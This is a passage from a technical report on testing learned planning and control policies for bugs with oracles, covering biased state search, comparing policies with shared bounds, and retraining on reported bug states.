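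A tester might also use the oracle's recall on planted faults to estimate the total number of bugs. If the oracle found 60 per cent of the planted faults and there are 180 confirmed bugs, the estimated total is about 300. This is only an estimate, since real bugs may be harder to find than planted ones. With a recall of 30 per cent, the estimate would be 600 bugs, which the 500 cleared states rule out.

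A gap just above the tolerance counts the same in the bug rate as one ten times as large, so it helps to report the average gap as well. Eisenhut and colleagues note that their oracles already produce lower bounds on the gap and could be designed to maximize them. For the states A, B and C in the earlier table, the gaps are at least 3, 13 and 0 and at most 18, 28 and 4. The average gap is therefore between 5.3 and 16.7, whatever the tolerance.

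### Why a bug search doesn't give a failure rate

Test generators often search for states where the policy is likely to do badly. This is a good way to find bugs, but the share of bugs among those states depends on how extensively the generator searched.

Steinmetz and colleagues tried biasing their random walks toward states from which the policy needed a long run or failed. In Blocksworld, this raised the share of states with a missed goal from 8.5 to 64.4 per cent. Both tests used the same policy and the exact oracle, so the whole difference came from the choice of states. The 64 per cent quoted at the start of this report is from the biased search.

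Eisenhut and colleagues tried more refined biases in 2024. One favours states from which the policy's run nearly returns to a state it has already visited, another favours runs with detours, and a third favours runs whose estimated distance to the goal does not shrink steadily. The policy and the oracle stayed the same in each row of this table.

| Domain | Unbiased walks | Near-loops | Detours | Unsteady progress |
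|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 47.6% | 81.4% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Woodworking | 55.6% | 75.9% | 81.1% | 88.5% |
| Floortile | 11.3% | 4.1% | 5.2% | 4.0% |

In Floortile, all three biases lowered the flag rate, possibly because they led the walks towards dead ends, where a failure isn't a bug.

Even the unbiased walks don't estimate the policy's failure rate in deployment. They take random actions, so they can reach states the policy would never enter in normal use. They may also miss situations that arise often in practice.

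A biased search can make a policy's failure rate look much higher than it is. Suppose a delivery robot fails in half of all narrow corridors and nowhere else, and these corridors make up 2 per cent of the situations it meets. Its failure rate is 1 per cent, but if a biased search draws 80 per cent of its states from corridors, 40 per cent of the tested states will be failures. A tester who knows how common corridors are can correct this by calculating 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0 = 1 per cent, provided the tested corridors are typical. Most searches also favour states in ways that are hard to express as a probability, so it is simpler to use one set of states to find bugs and a separate random sample to measure the failure rate.

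### Comparing two policies

A tester who only wants to know which of two policies is better doesn't need the optimal value. For policies A and B in the same state,

Δ_A(s) − Δ_B(s) = (V*(s) − V^A(s)) − (V*(s) − V^B(s)) = V^B(s) − V^A(s)

When the tester compares two policies, the optimal value cancels, so slack in its bounds does not affect the comparison. The tester can run both policies from the same random sample of states, with enough runs to allow for noise, and compare their average results.

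Counts of confirmed bugs are less reliable for this purpose, especially when the oracle builds its bound from each policy's own plan. Suppose the cheapest route from some state costs 10. Policy A's route costs 14, and Aras finds a shortcut that lowers this to 12. Policy B takes a completely different route that costs 20, and Aras finds nothing better nearby.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
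| Cost of the policy's run | 14 | 20 |
| Best plan found near that run | 12 | 20 |
| Verdict with the policy's own bound | bug | undecided |
| Verdict with the shared bound of 12 | bug, gap at least 2 | bug, gap at least 8 |

With separate bounds, testing confirms one bug in A and none in B, although B wastes more than twice as much. Comparing related states can mislead in the same way, because if a policy is equally bad everywhere, the oracle has no good run to use as a bound.

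The remedy is to test both policies on the same states and judge both by the best bound found for either. Then a bound that confirms a bug in A at some state also confirms one in B, unless B does better there, so B can have fewer confirmed bugs only if it does better in some of the states. Sharing the states also matters because the biases described above depend on a policy's own runs and would otherwise produce a different set of states for each policy.

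Even an exact count of bugs can rank two policies differently from their average losses. If one policy loses 1 unit in every state and another loses 50 units in a tenth of the states and nothing elsewhere, their bug rates at zero tolerance are 100 and 10 per cent, but their average losses are 1 and 5 units. The tester has to decide whether frequent small losses or rare large ones matter more in the application.

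### Using test results to choose and retrain policies

Training produces many intermediate policies, from which a developer has to pick one. Eisenhut and colleagues proposed in *On Picking Good Policies* (2025) to rank them partly by testing them for bugs on validation tasks. Sievers and colleagues examined the policy selected by this "test score". Their results don't show whether the score is a good way to choose a policy, because they didn't compare the selected policy with ones chosen in other ways. They did find that it left room for improvement. In Floortile, for example, it solved 22 of 60 tasks, while running it alongside nine others solved 33.

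When a developer selects the policy with the fewest confirmed bugs from many candidates, the winner may be good, but it may also have bugs that the oracle happens to miss. The developer should therefore check the winner on new states, preferably with a different kind of oracle, and compare its average result with those of the runners-up.

Test results can also guide further training. In the 2025 experiments by Eniser and colleagues, a program creates 500 or 1,000 pairs of states before training. Each pair consists of an easier and a harder version of the same situation. The program tests the policy on these pairs 50 times during training and adds each reported bug to a list. A state reported repeatedly appears on the list several times, so training returns to it more often.

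The program starts some training runs from this list and the rest from ordinary starting states. The probability of using the list is

p = α(1 − c)

where c is the average change in reward from one run to the next, as a fraction of the highest reward, and α is 0.5 in five of the six games. If rewards change by 20 per cent on average, 40 per cent of the runs start from a reported bug. When training is less stable, the program returns to ordinary starting states more often.

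The method worked best in LunarLander and Highway, where policies trained with it had fewer reported bugs than ordinarily trained ones at every reward level that Eniser and colleagues compared. Go To Object and Dynamic Obstacle, two grid games, showed smaller improvements. In Intersection, a driving game, the number of reported bugs fell at some reward levels and rose at another. In BipedalWalker, it fell only among policies with rewards between 230 and 250. The method produced high-reward policies slightly less often than ordinary training, although some runs still reached the top rewards in every game.

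Eniser and colleagues suggest that unstable training explains some of the weaker results, because training on bug states may make the policy lose its ability to play from the ordinary start. They also warn that if a game has few bug states, the policy may overfit to them, so they lowered α to 0.35 in Go To Object.

The bug counts come from the same pool of states that supplied the extra starting points, so part of the improvement may be limited to those states. Counting bugs in a second pool that the program never uses for training would show how far the improvement extends. He et al., who retrained policies on runs that their challengers had won, reported the change in average return rather than bug counts. That measure needs no oracle, and it doesn't improve just because a policy's mistakes move to states where the oracle fails to find them.
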